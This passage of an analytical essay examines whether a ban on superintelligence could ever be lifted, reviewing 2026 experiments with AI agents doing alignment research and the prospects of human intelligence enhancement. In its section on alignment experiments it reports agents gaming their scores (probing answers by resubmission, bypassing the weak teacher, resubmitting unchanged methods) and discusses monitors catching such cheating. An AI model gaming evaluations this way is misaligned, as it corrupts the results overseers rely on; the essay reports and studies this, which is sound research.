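The statement does not say who would judge or how much agreement counts as "broad". Suppose "broad" means 90% of experts, and 15% of experts believe that no superintelligence could ever be safe. Evidence that convinced everyone else would still not end the ban. People who welcome a permanent ban could therefore bring one about by remaining unconvinced, even if they were sincere.

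Tegmark wants the judges to be independent experts with no financial interest in the result. This would exclude people at AI companies, who might approve too readily, but other judges have interests too. Officials might owe their jobs to the ban, and a government whose companies were behind in AI might prefer that nobody advance.

Ball also worries that the people deciding whether an AI system is safe would weigh other concerns. He imagines a future GPT-7 that is very good for society but displaces jobs. He expects that none of the nine Supreme Court justices, if asked to vote, would say it would take over the world, but that a panel including unions and other interested groups might block it anyway. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger. He said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement that companies make a good quantitative case that their system will not overthrow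 the US government.

A ban could also become permanent through a series of reasonable delays. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps deciding to wait. Even consistent decision-makers might never act if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy. They can expect to live through a long delay and may benefit from the extra safety, and by the time they are old, others in the same position have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. The MIRI draft would create something close to such a body, though the United States and China could agree to override it.

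The ban's drafters could make needless delay less likely by specifying in advance who decides whether to lift it and how much risk is acceptable. They could also limit that decision to the risk of losing control of AI, and require governments to vote periodically to keep the ban. Regular votes would prevent delay by default, but could also end the ban before anyone had solved alignment. None of these rules would help if the necessary evidence could come only from AI that the ban forbids.

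### When permanence is a reason to reject a ban

A ban could still be the right choice even if the circularity argument is correct and the ban would never end. Even in Bostrom's model, the best choice would be never to launch superintelligence if it were almost certain to kill everyone and nothing could reduce the risk. Carlsmith adds that people who reject all restraint would in effect be saying "our plan is to die" if human survival did require holding AI back.

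The argument counts against a ban when the ban gives up more than it needs to. If closely supervised AI could make superintelligence much safer at little risk, a ban that ruled out this help would give up most of the benefits for very little extra protection. Drafters could fix this by allowing the help and keeping the rest of the ban. If no such help were safe enough, people would have to choose between never building superintelligence and building it while it was still dangerous. They would need to compare the danger with the benefits, and the ban's circularity would not show which was greater.

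## What AI systems have contributed to alignment research so far

In 2026 several groups tested AI agents on alignment problems or similar research questions. The agents did very well when a problem had a clear score and badly when it didn't. They have not yet done anything that people clearly could not have done with more time.

### Problems with a clear score

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about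 half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closes. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 80%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 36% instead of 50%, and a method that makes no progress on one of them scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

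Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. For all ten misbehaviours, their top method also improved results on a benchmark they had not been told about. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly every kind of misbehaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 human researchers who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after 6.4 hours on average.

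Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison between the humans and the agents, because the humans could not learn from their results. Each human had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the experimenters then tested. The agents saw the scores of about 150 attempts, so an agent whose method scored zero could try something else. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

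Picking the best of 150 attempts also favors lucky results. If random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it really was, and the best of four only about 3 points better. The size of Claude's lead depends on the human baseline too. On deception, Anthropic's chart compares Claude's 85% with six researchers' average of 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

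Anthropic therefore uses the result to argue for dividing the work. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents found. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues give for each agent, five agents can make and test about 150 attempts in 48 hours for about $960, not counting the chips they train on. That is less than the $1,200 cost of eight hours of one researcher's time, which yields one untested idea.

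People could almost certainly have found these methods too, but more slowly. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% built on a single published technique. In one test, agents that skipped the initial literature review closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%, though the researchers ran each version only once. Giving agents a human-written idea to start from made no difference, but this doesn't show that they could do without human research, since they had all read plenty of it.

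A smaller trial came closer to having AI align its successors, as Leike and others want. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested over 50 solutions, and the best brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the model's score on that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Anthropic's staff had also done slightly better with their usual methods.

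An earlier version of the paper had a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title adds "well-characterized", which describes the main limit of the work. Agents can start improving a score only after somebody has noticed a failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, so agents could make far fewer attempts at fixing them.

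### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which copies of Claude beat two human researchers, was about how people might supervise AI smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitated this situation in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with two small models, a weak teacher and a strong student. The teacher labelled examples, such as which of two chatbot answers was better, and the copies of Claude had to train the student using only those unreliable labels.

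They measured success by the share of lost performance that a method recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the difference in accuracy between a weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model 80%, a student trained by the teacher would be right 64.6% of the time at the researchers' score and 79.4% at the agents' score.

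The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The agents could also invent new methods, whereas the people were tuning old ones.

Their result was less useful than one would expect from a score of 0.97. The method that achieved that score also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics and not on programming. When Anthropic used its real training system to try one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were found on.

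The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On the programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. In the later experiment on ten failures, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents were resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, so the low figure may not hold for an AI that was.

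One method in this experiment, which Wen and colleagues call alien, comes closest to an idea that people might have missed. It checks whether each of the teacher's labels fits the way the strong model groups similar examples, and trains only on the half that fits best. It recovered 0.75 of the lost performance. The agents also succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. But the researchers could understand all of these methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's view that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least when researchers can use a score for much of the evaluation. It also suggests that people could have come up with these ideas themselves.

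Another Anthropic project needed even less human involvement. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak. It outperformed simpler automatic methods that did not adapt as they ran. That is good evidence that the agent is useful, but it does not show how long people would have taken to do the same work.

### Experiments that need judgement

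Most research does not come with a score, so someone has to decide which experiment would answer the question and whether the answer is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on this kind of work in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave the agent the main question from a paper that was not yet public, so it could not have seen the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, and had spent months on the problem, then graded the agent's work.

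They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, by a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. This matters for safety because personality can affect whether a model cheats. The other was about an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate allowance for chips.

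The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the paper on personality a 2 and the paper on the alarm a 1. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "highly non-scientific".

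AI reviewers had identified many of the same faults while there was still time to act. The agents added caveats and made smaller claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. It's not clear how good the AI reviewers were, though, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. They have not tested the strongest models, but plan to use Fable 5 and Opus 5 next. Although the result is a good guide to what AI could do in mid-2026, it is therefore a poor guide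 to what AI will do in 2028.

In both cases, people had already done the work, taking months where the agents took days. The original researchers judged their own work to be much better than the agents', but AI that handled the engineering would still have saved them a great deal of time.

The graders also caught the errors easily, but they had already worked out their own answers. Nobody will already have an answer when an AI presents a method for aligning superintelligence, so the graders' success doesn't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' fear of convincing but wrong research.

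People seem to matter most at the start of a project. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how humans direct AI agents that are creating benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from human ideas, but they started with benchmarks that people had chosen, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to decide what to measure. That may explain the different results. *Aligning Autoresearch* also tested whether agents could locate where an AI had cheated, and they were not good enough at it. Agents that cannot find cheating would be unreliable auditors of one another's alignment research.

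Companies have been using AI for routine parts of alignment research. Transformer reports that even before AI coding assistants became popular in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using models to interpret the inner workings of other models and watch for misuse. Companies also use AI to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and people could read only a tiny fraction of what companies now check.

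### Conceptual questions

The evidence is thinnest for conceptual questions, such as whether a weak model's good behaviour is evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the non-profit Redwood Research of whether AI can judge arguments about such questions.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper and colleagues combine three benchmarks into a single measure. One of them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, contains 560 short texts that each defend a position in decision theory, philosophy, AI safety or a similar field, along with 1,461 arguments against these positions. Experts have rated how good each argument is. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

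This is a sensible test of whether AI has reached the level of human experts, but it can't show that AI has passed them. A model that noticed a flaw all the experts had missed would lose marks. A test built by 19th-century physicists would have penalised a model for doubting the aether. There are also only 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the arguments must have been rated by only one expert each, who may be wrong.

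The test also concerns judging arguments, which is different from inventing a theory. Alignment's hardest conceptual work, such as Kosoy's theory of agents, requires both. If any step in alignment is beyond human intelligence, it is probably a conceptual one, but conceptual work is where researchers have the fewest ways to tell whether AI has contributed. Humans can at least answer the questions in this test, since they supplied the answers.

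### What nobody has tested

Chen and colleagues' longest run lasted a week, while the dispute over premise 2 is about decades. No experiment has compared how much alignment research progresses over many years with and without AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, but that finding is about capabilities, and there seems to be no equivalent figure for alignment.

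Nobody has tested the alignment of a system beyond human ability, because no such system exists. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a very small step in that direction, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on the index of general capability that Chen and colleagues used. Bowkis and colleagues say that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, whose misbehaviour is often obvious. The experiments with weak teachers simulate a larger gap, but the researchers know the right answers and can check the student against them.

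Researchers also have no agreed way to decide when an AI can be trusted to do safety research on its own. The alignment researchers whom Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for this.

### An experiment to separate the two kinds of dependence

A long enough experiment could help show whether people without AI are only slower, as speed-up dependence implies, or get permanently stuck, as strict dependence implies.

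Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of a completed research project and measuring how well they continue it compared with people. This would be a good first test of AI, but because people have already finished those projects, it could never reveal a problem that people cannot solve. Shadow evaluations have the same limitation.

The experiment therefore needs unsolved problems whose answers can be checked. For example, one group could train a hidden fault into a model and record what it is, and other groups could try to find and remove it. AI could design the hardest faults, so that they aren't limited to what a person would think of. Researchers could also try to predict how often a network will do something rare, as ARC hopes to, and then run the network enough times to check the prediction.

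The organisers could recruit 100 experienced researchers and randomly divide them into 20 teams of five. Ten teams would use a frozen model as much as they liked, and ten would use no AI except as an object of study. All the teams would have the same computing power and 100 problems, arranged from easy to extremely hard. The human-only teams could not read the other teams' results or any outside research done with AI. This separation would be difficult to enforce, and existing studies have not tried it. Even the 28 researchers in Anthropic's experiment could use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas.

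The following invented results show how many problems the average team might have solved.

| Years of work | With AI | Without AI, if people are only four times slower | Without AI, if some problems are beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 75 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 85 | 60 | 31 |

After two years, the human-only teams have solved the same number of problems whether people without AI are only slower or can't solve some problems at all, so a short experiment couldn't distinguish the two cases. If people are only slower, the human-only teams reach 60 problems after eight years, which the teams with AI reached in two. If some problems are beyond them, they have almost stopped making progress by then.

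Any experiment has to end, so a team that had stalled at 31 problems might still solve another in its ninth year. The organisers could check whether all the human-only teams had failed on the same problems. If each team had an independent 20% chance of solving a particular problem in eight years, at least one of the ten would succeed 89% of the time. If all ten failed on dozens of problems that the teams with AI solved, that would suggest a limit shared by the human-only teams.

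Researchers could then show the human-only teams part of a solution. If that hint was enough for the teams to solve the problem, they had lacked an idea that a larger field might have supplied. If experts could not follow even the complete solution, the case that solving alignment strictly requires AI would be much stronger.

Eight years of this would cost $160 million, not counting computing power, at the $200,000 per person that Kosoy's group spends each year. It would also take about a sixth as many people as worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. A government planning a ban for decades could afford that, but it would wait a long time for the answer.

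If the human-only teams kept up, the frozen model might have been too weak to give the other teams an advantage, as Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest the models of mid-2026 would be. If the human-only teams fell permanently behind, this would show that AI was necessary, but a ban that left the frozen model in use would already allow the help they needed. The circularity argument holds only if the teams with the frozen model also stall, on problems that teams with a more capable model can solve. To test this, the organisers would need a third group of teams with access to each new model as it appeared, which would require an exception to a ban on new models.

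## How much human intelligence could be raised, and how soon

Even if teams without AI got permanently stuck in such an experiment, a government could keep its ban and try to produce smarter researchers. Whether that would work depends on how much people can raise human intelligence, and how soon.

Supporters of enhancement aim very high. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. Benson-Tilsen's target of one-in-a-trillion ability is about seven standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 205. No test could measure that reliably, because there is nobody to calibrate it on. Yudkowsky and Soares's target of one or two steps beyond Einstein is vaguer and may be less demanding. The only genetic method on sale would add about 3 to 7 points.

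### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each before doctors transfer one. The laboratory then calculates each embryo's polygenic score for a trait by adding up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with that trait in a large study. The parents can pick the embryo with the highest score. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus sell this service (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026). Much of the business concerns disease, but USC Dornsife reports that one company also lets parents select for predicted cognitive ability, education and household income.

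The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is

E(max of n) × r × σ/√2

Here σ is the standard deviation of IQ, 15 points, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. Someone whose score is one standard deviation above average will have an IQ about r × σ points above average. Scores among embryos from one couple have only half the population's variance, so the formula divides by √2. E(max of n) is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos will be above their average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

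A score that explains 5% of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of √0.05, or about 0.224. Selecting from ten embryos then gives a gain of 1.54 × 0.224 × 10.6, or about 3.7 IQ points. If the score explains 16%, the correlation is 0.4 and the gain is about 6.5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 5% | Gain if the score explains 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
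| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 10.6 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 13.8 points |

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, got similar results by simulating embryos from the genomes of real adults. Their score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Selection added about 3 points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the typical number from one round of IVF.

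People who disagree about enhancement mostly accept these numbers. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos and 11.5 from selecting among 200. It argues for going much further and concludes that selection needs to be replaced with something better. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, though larger effects could build up over several generations.

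In practice the gain would often be smaller, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the second-best may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used data from two groups of real patients to account for such losses. It estimated that selecting with the best polygenic score available in 2016 would add only 0.4 to 0.7 IQ points, compared with about 3 in the ideal case.

The gain is also an average, and any one child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues give the example of parents of average IQ who select from ten embryos using a better score than the one they tested. The child's IQ would probably be between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average. The same researchers also checked their method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’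 probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

Small average gains would barely enlarge the supply of potential researchers. If a million children each gained 6.5 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the number above 145 would rise from about 1,350 to about 5,100, but several million people are already above that level. The gains also would not produce anyone beyond the present human range. Starting with gifted parents would make little difference. If both parents had an IQ of 145 and passed on 60% of their advantage, their children would average 127, and selection would raise that to about 134.

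### Why scores work less well between siblings

The formula accounts for siblings' scores varying less than strangers' scores, but r can also be lower between siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, explains that a score succeeds partly by identifying someone's ancestry, or by predicting what their parents are like and so what kind of home they grew up in. Embryos from one couple share the same ancestry and parents, so this information does not help in choosing between them.

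Suppose parents with a certain genetic variant tend to read to their children more, and the reading raises test scores. A study of unrelated people would link the variant to higher scores even if inheriting it had no effect on the child, in which case selecting embryos for it would achieve nothing. If effects like this cut r from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 6.5 points to 3.3.

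How much r falls depends on the trait. *Developmental Correlates of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment* found that scores for education lost about half their effect when researchers compared non-identical twins, while scores for cognition lost less. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore says companies need to test their scores on pairs of siblings. Researchers can also build scores from family data, and *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* found that these scores are less confounded.

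One company has reported a genetic score that explains about 16% of the variation in a short reasoning test, with an effect only about an eighth smaller when siblings are compared. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then add about 5.8 IQ points. The company argues that short tests measure ability poorly, and that correcting for this would raise the gain to roughly 7.4 points. It tested the score on families kept out of the training data, which is the right kind of test, but it has not published enough detail for anyone outside the company to rebuild the score and check the figure.

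The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* is more sceptical. Using a large study of siblings, it calculates that selecting from ten embryos could add at most about 6 points, even with the best possible genetic score of the usual kind. That is less than the 8 points by which a person's test result typically changes between two tests a month apart. It also describes studies in which the same genetic variants seemed to raise a trait when children inherited them and lower it when only their parents had them. The article tentatively attributes this to an unknown source of error in the scores rather than to variants having opposite effects.

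The company could be right that noisy tests make this ceiling too low. But the dispute hardly matters for alignment, because even the highest estimate is less than a tenth of the 105 points between an average person and Benson-Tilsen's target.

### Eggs from stem cells, and many generations in a dish

Doctors cannot safely collect many more eggs for IVF than they do now. A laboratory might avoid this limit by turning skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs. Parents could then choose from hundreds of embryos. If they chose the highest-scoring of 500 embryos, using a genetic score that explains 16% of the variation in IQ, the formula gives a gain of about 13 IQ points.

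The same technology would allow iterated embryo selection, a much more powerful method. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make more embryos, and repeat. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* says this could theoretically raise a trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. Carl Shulman described the method in 2009, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested it might be the only one, apart from whole brain emulation, with a large enough effect to matter for AI.

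If each round added 6.5 points, 16 rounds would add about 104, nearly enough to reach Benson-Tilsen's target starting from average donors. But the gain per round would shrink, because each round uses up some of the genetic differences that selection depends on, and because the score would become less reliable as the embryos became less like the people in the original studies.

There is some evidence that polygenic scores still predict outcomes at the edge of the present range. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a linear relationship, in which people whose scores were three standard deviations above average did one to two standard deviations better in adult cognitive and educational outcomes. Nobody has data on people with scores far beyond that. Animal breeding suggests that large changes are possible but can cause health problems. Breeders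 have produced chickens several times heavier than their wild ancestors, but many of these birds have weak legs and hearts.

The main obstacle is reliably making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers bred mice from eggs grown entirely in a dish from stem cells, but human cells have proved harder. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which dates from about the same time, reported that researchers were talking of helping infertile couples this way within five or ten years, but ten years later no clinic offers it. The paper put iterated selection more than ten years away and possibly decades, at a cost of $1 million to $100 million for the first embryos. It also noted that people once expected human cloning to arrive soon, and as far as anyone knows it never has.

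Cloning would be simpler than iterated selection, but many countries forbid it. According to the same analysis, a clone of an exceptionally able person might be three or four standard deviations above average. Strict dependence would require people more able than any who already exist, and cloning could not produce them.

### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing changes DNA directly instead of choosing among existing combinations. Doctors already use it to treat disease by editing a single gene. The New World describes how American and British regulators approved one such treatment, Casgevy, for sickle-cell disease in late 2023. Doctors take blood-forming cells from the patient, edit them and put them back. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so raising it much would mean making many different edits in one embryo without damaging it.

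In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce someone's risk of conditions such as coronary artery disease. The paper cites predictions that such editing will become feasible within three decades. But it models diseases, some of which have variants with unusually large effects, and doesn't estimate any gain in intelligence.

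Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. People inherit nearby stretches of DNA together, so a variant can predict intelligence merely because it is near another variant that affects intelligence. The predictive variant is good enough for choosing an embryo, because the embryo has both, but editing that variant alone would not raise intelligence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each edit to a variant that really affects intelligence adds 0.3 points, and that only one edit in five changes such a variant. A gain of 30 points would then need 500 edits. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, the embryo would have about a 39% chance of being harmed. Better data would reduce the number of wasted edits, but the tools would also have to become far safer.

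Companies and commentators don't expect large-scale human gene editing soon. SynBioBeta quotes Herasight as saying that editing many genes "may be quite a few years away", although Herasight sells embryo selection and so has a commercial reason to say this. Medical Brief says precise human gene editing at scale is some decades off.

The law is a further obstacle. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted*, from a group that campaigns against such uses of genetics, says scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit making genetically modified children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Embryo selection faces fewer restrictions. Carmi Lab says it is legal at least in the United States, and *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* says clinics in some countries already screen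 embryos for disease risk. A government that wanted edited researchers to help solve alignment might therefore have to repeal its ban on modifying children before it could lift the ban on self-improving AI.

### Enhancing people who are already adults

Methods for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but they have the least evidence. If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists research on enhancement. For adults, it lists an argument that people might be able to edit the genes in their own brains, and an essay described there as speculations about brain–computer interfaces. Neither is an experiment showing that anyone became more intelligent.

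Editing genes in an adult's brain would be harder than editing them in blood. Doctors can remove blood-forming cells, edit them, check the results and return the good ones, but they would have to edit billions of brain cells in place. Even perfect editing might do little in an adult, because some of the genetic variants that affect intelligence probably act while the brain is developing.

Brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a machine through electrodes, have achieved more, letting paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer. These uses restore lost abilities, and no one has shown that an implant can make a healthy person better at mathematics or philosophy. Most of the effort and money goes into helping patients, and a surgeon would need strong evidence of benefit before operating on a healthy researcher.

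Whole brain emulation is even further off. It would require scanning a brain in enough detail to capture how each cell behaves, then running a working copy on a computer. Scientists had mapped the connections among the 302 nerve cells of a tiny worm by 1986, and among the roughly 140,000 in an adult fruit fly's brain by 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion. If the largest mapped nervous system kept doubling every 4.3 years, as it did on average between 1986 and 2024, scientists would map a human brain in about 2106.

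A trend based on two points is very crude, and better microscopes could make the date much earlier. But an emulation needs more than a map of connections. Scientists have had the worm's map for 40 years and still cannot fully reproduce the worm's behaviour from it.

A faithful emulation of a researcher would be no more intelligent than the original, but it might run ten times as fast, and its owners could make a thousand copies. If the copies kept human values, they would provide a large supply of labour. They would not help with a step that is beyond any present human mind unless the builders later modified them.

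### Medical and moral objections

Even the mildest method requires IVF, which Carmi Lab points out is expensive, invasive and carries some risk for the mother. Couples who could conceive without IVF would be taking that risk for a few IQ points. *Foretelling the Future* calls polygenic screening experimental, since most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children whose parents used it.

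Selecting embryos for intelligence may also raise the risk of anorexia and autism, which Carmi Lab says are genetically correlated with higher IQ. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found some support for the link with autism within families, where siblings with higher genetic scores for autism did slightly better on cognitive tests at 16. Selecting from ten embryos would probably change the risk very little. Iterated selection is more worrying because it would repeat the choice many times before anyone could see the result in a living person.

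Parents could screen embryos for several traits at once, but the gain in intelligence would then be smaller, because the embryo with the best score for intelligence will rarely have the best score for everything else.

Mistakes in heritable editing would pass to later generations. Embryo selection avoids this danger because it only involves choosing among embryos the couple might have had anyway.

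The moral objections go back to the early 20th century, when governments forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics, and the Nazis murdered people in its name too. Companies today leave the choice to parents, which is an important difference. But a government trying to solve alignment this way would have its own reasons for wanting certain children to be born. It might begin by paying for IVF and later pressure couples who declined.

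Martschenko and Trejo worry about a society of genetic haves and have-nots. They quote a co-founder of Genomic Prediction who expected parents to want a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into MIT. Public funding could make the service free, but not equally useful to everyone. Carmi Lab warns that genetic scores for IQ work considerably worse outside European populations, so people of European descent would gain the most until researchers collected better data on others.

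It is still unclear whether enhancement would be wrong if it were the only way to align superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people have to weigh the practical and ethical problems of enhancement against the danger of extinction. That argument is weaker during an effective ban, which would already have removed the immediate danger. A government could then wait for safer methods, though waiting would prolong the ban.

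### When enhanced researchers could start work

Scientists have to develop a method that works on embryos and get it approved, and then the children need 20 to 30 years to grow up and train as researchers. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reports that the first child from polygenic selection was born in mid-2020, so the oldest such child is now six.

The table starts from 2026 and assumes that eggs made from stem cells will take 10 to 20 years to reach clinics, and iterated selection 15 to 35. These are rough guesses, because stem-cell research has followed no steady trend to extrapolate from. For embryo editing, the table uses the end of the three decades in *Heritable polygenic editing*.

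| Method | What people have shown so far | Possible gain in intelligence | When it might be ready | When the first researchers might start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from 5 to 10 embryos | Companies sell it | About 3 to 7 points | Now | 2046–2056 |
| Choosing from hundreds of embryos | Mice born from eggs grown from stem cells | About 13 points | 2036–2046 | 2056–2076 |
| Iterated selection | Only some of the steps, mostly in animals | Several standard deviations in theory | 2041–2061 | 2061–2091 |
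| Editing many genes in embryos | Edits to single genes | Unknown | By 2055 | 2075–2085 |
| Editing adult brains | Approved treatments for blood diseases | Unknown | No good estimate | Soon after it is ready |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Restored movement and speech in patients | None shown | No good estimate | Soon after they are ready |
| Whole brain emulation | A wiring map of a fruit fly's brain | More copies and higher speed at first | Perhaps next century | Soon after it is ready |

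The methods that could start soonest have the smallest effects. Unless someone finds a method that works on adults, producing researchers far above the present range of intelligence will require iterated selection or editing, which probably means waiting until the 2060s at the earliest.

Unusually gifted children might shorten the wait by beginning research at 16 or 18 instead of 25. A government that paid for stem-cell research on the scale of a space programme might also get results much faster than today's small field.

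Caution would lengthen the wait for enhanced researchers. A regulator would probably want to see the first enhanced children reach at least school age before allowing thousands more. If iterated selection was ready in 2050 and the regulator waited ten years, most of the enhanced researchers would start work between 2080 and 2090. Yudkowsky and Soares want society to increase intelligence only slowly. Raising it in two stages, with time to study the first group as adults, would add another 20 years or more.

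These dates are only for starting work. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reckoning, solving alignment would then take years or decades more.

### Whether enhancement needs AI too

If raising human intelligence required the kind of AI that the ban forbids, there would still be a circular dependency. Researchers would need smarter people to solve alignment, advanced AI to make people smarter, and a solution to alignment before they could have the advanced AI.

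None of the genetic methods clearly depends on AI. A polygenic score is a statistical estimate that researchers can improve by collecting DNA and good test results from more people. Making eggs from stem cells requires better laboratory techniques and then years of animal tests. AI could suggest which chemicals to try or design more precise gene-editing tools, but researchers were making progress with stem cells and gene editing long before AI could help.

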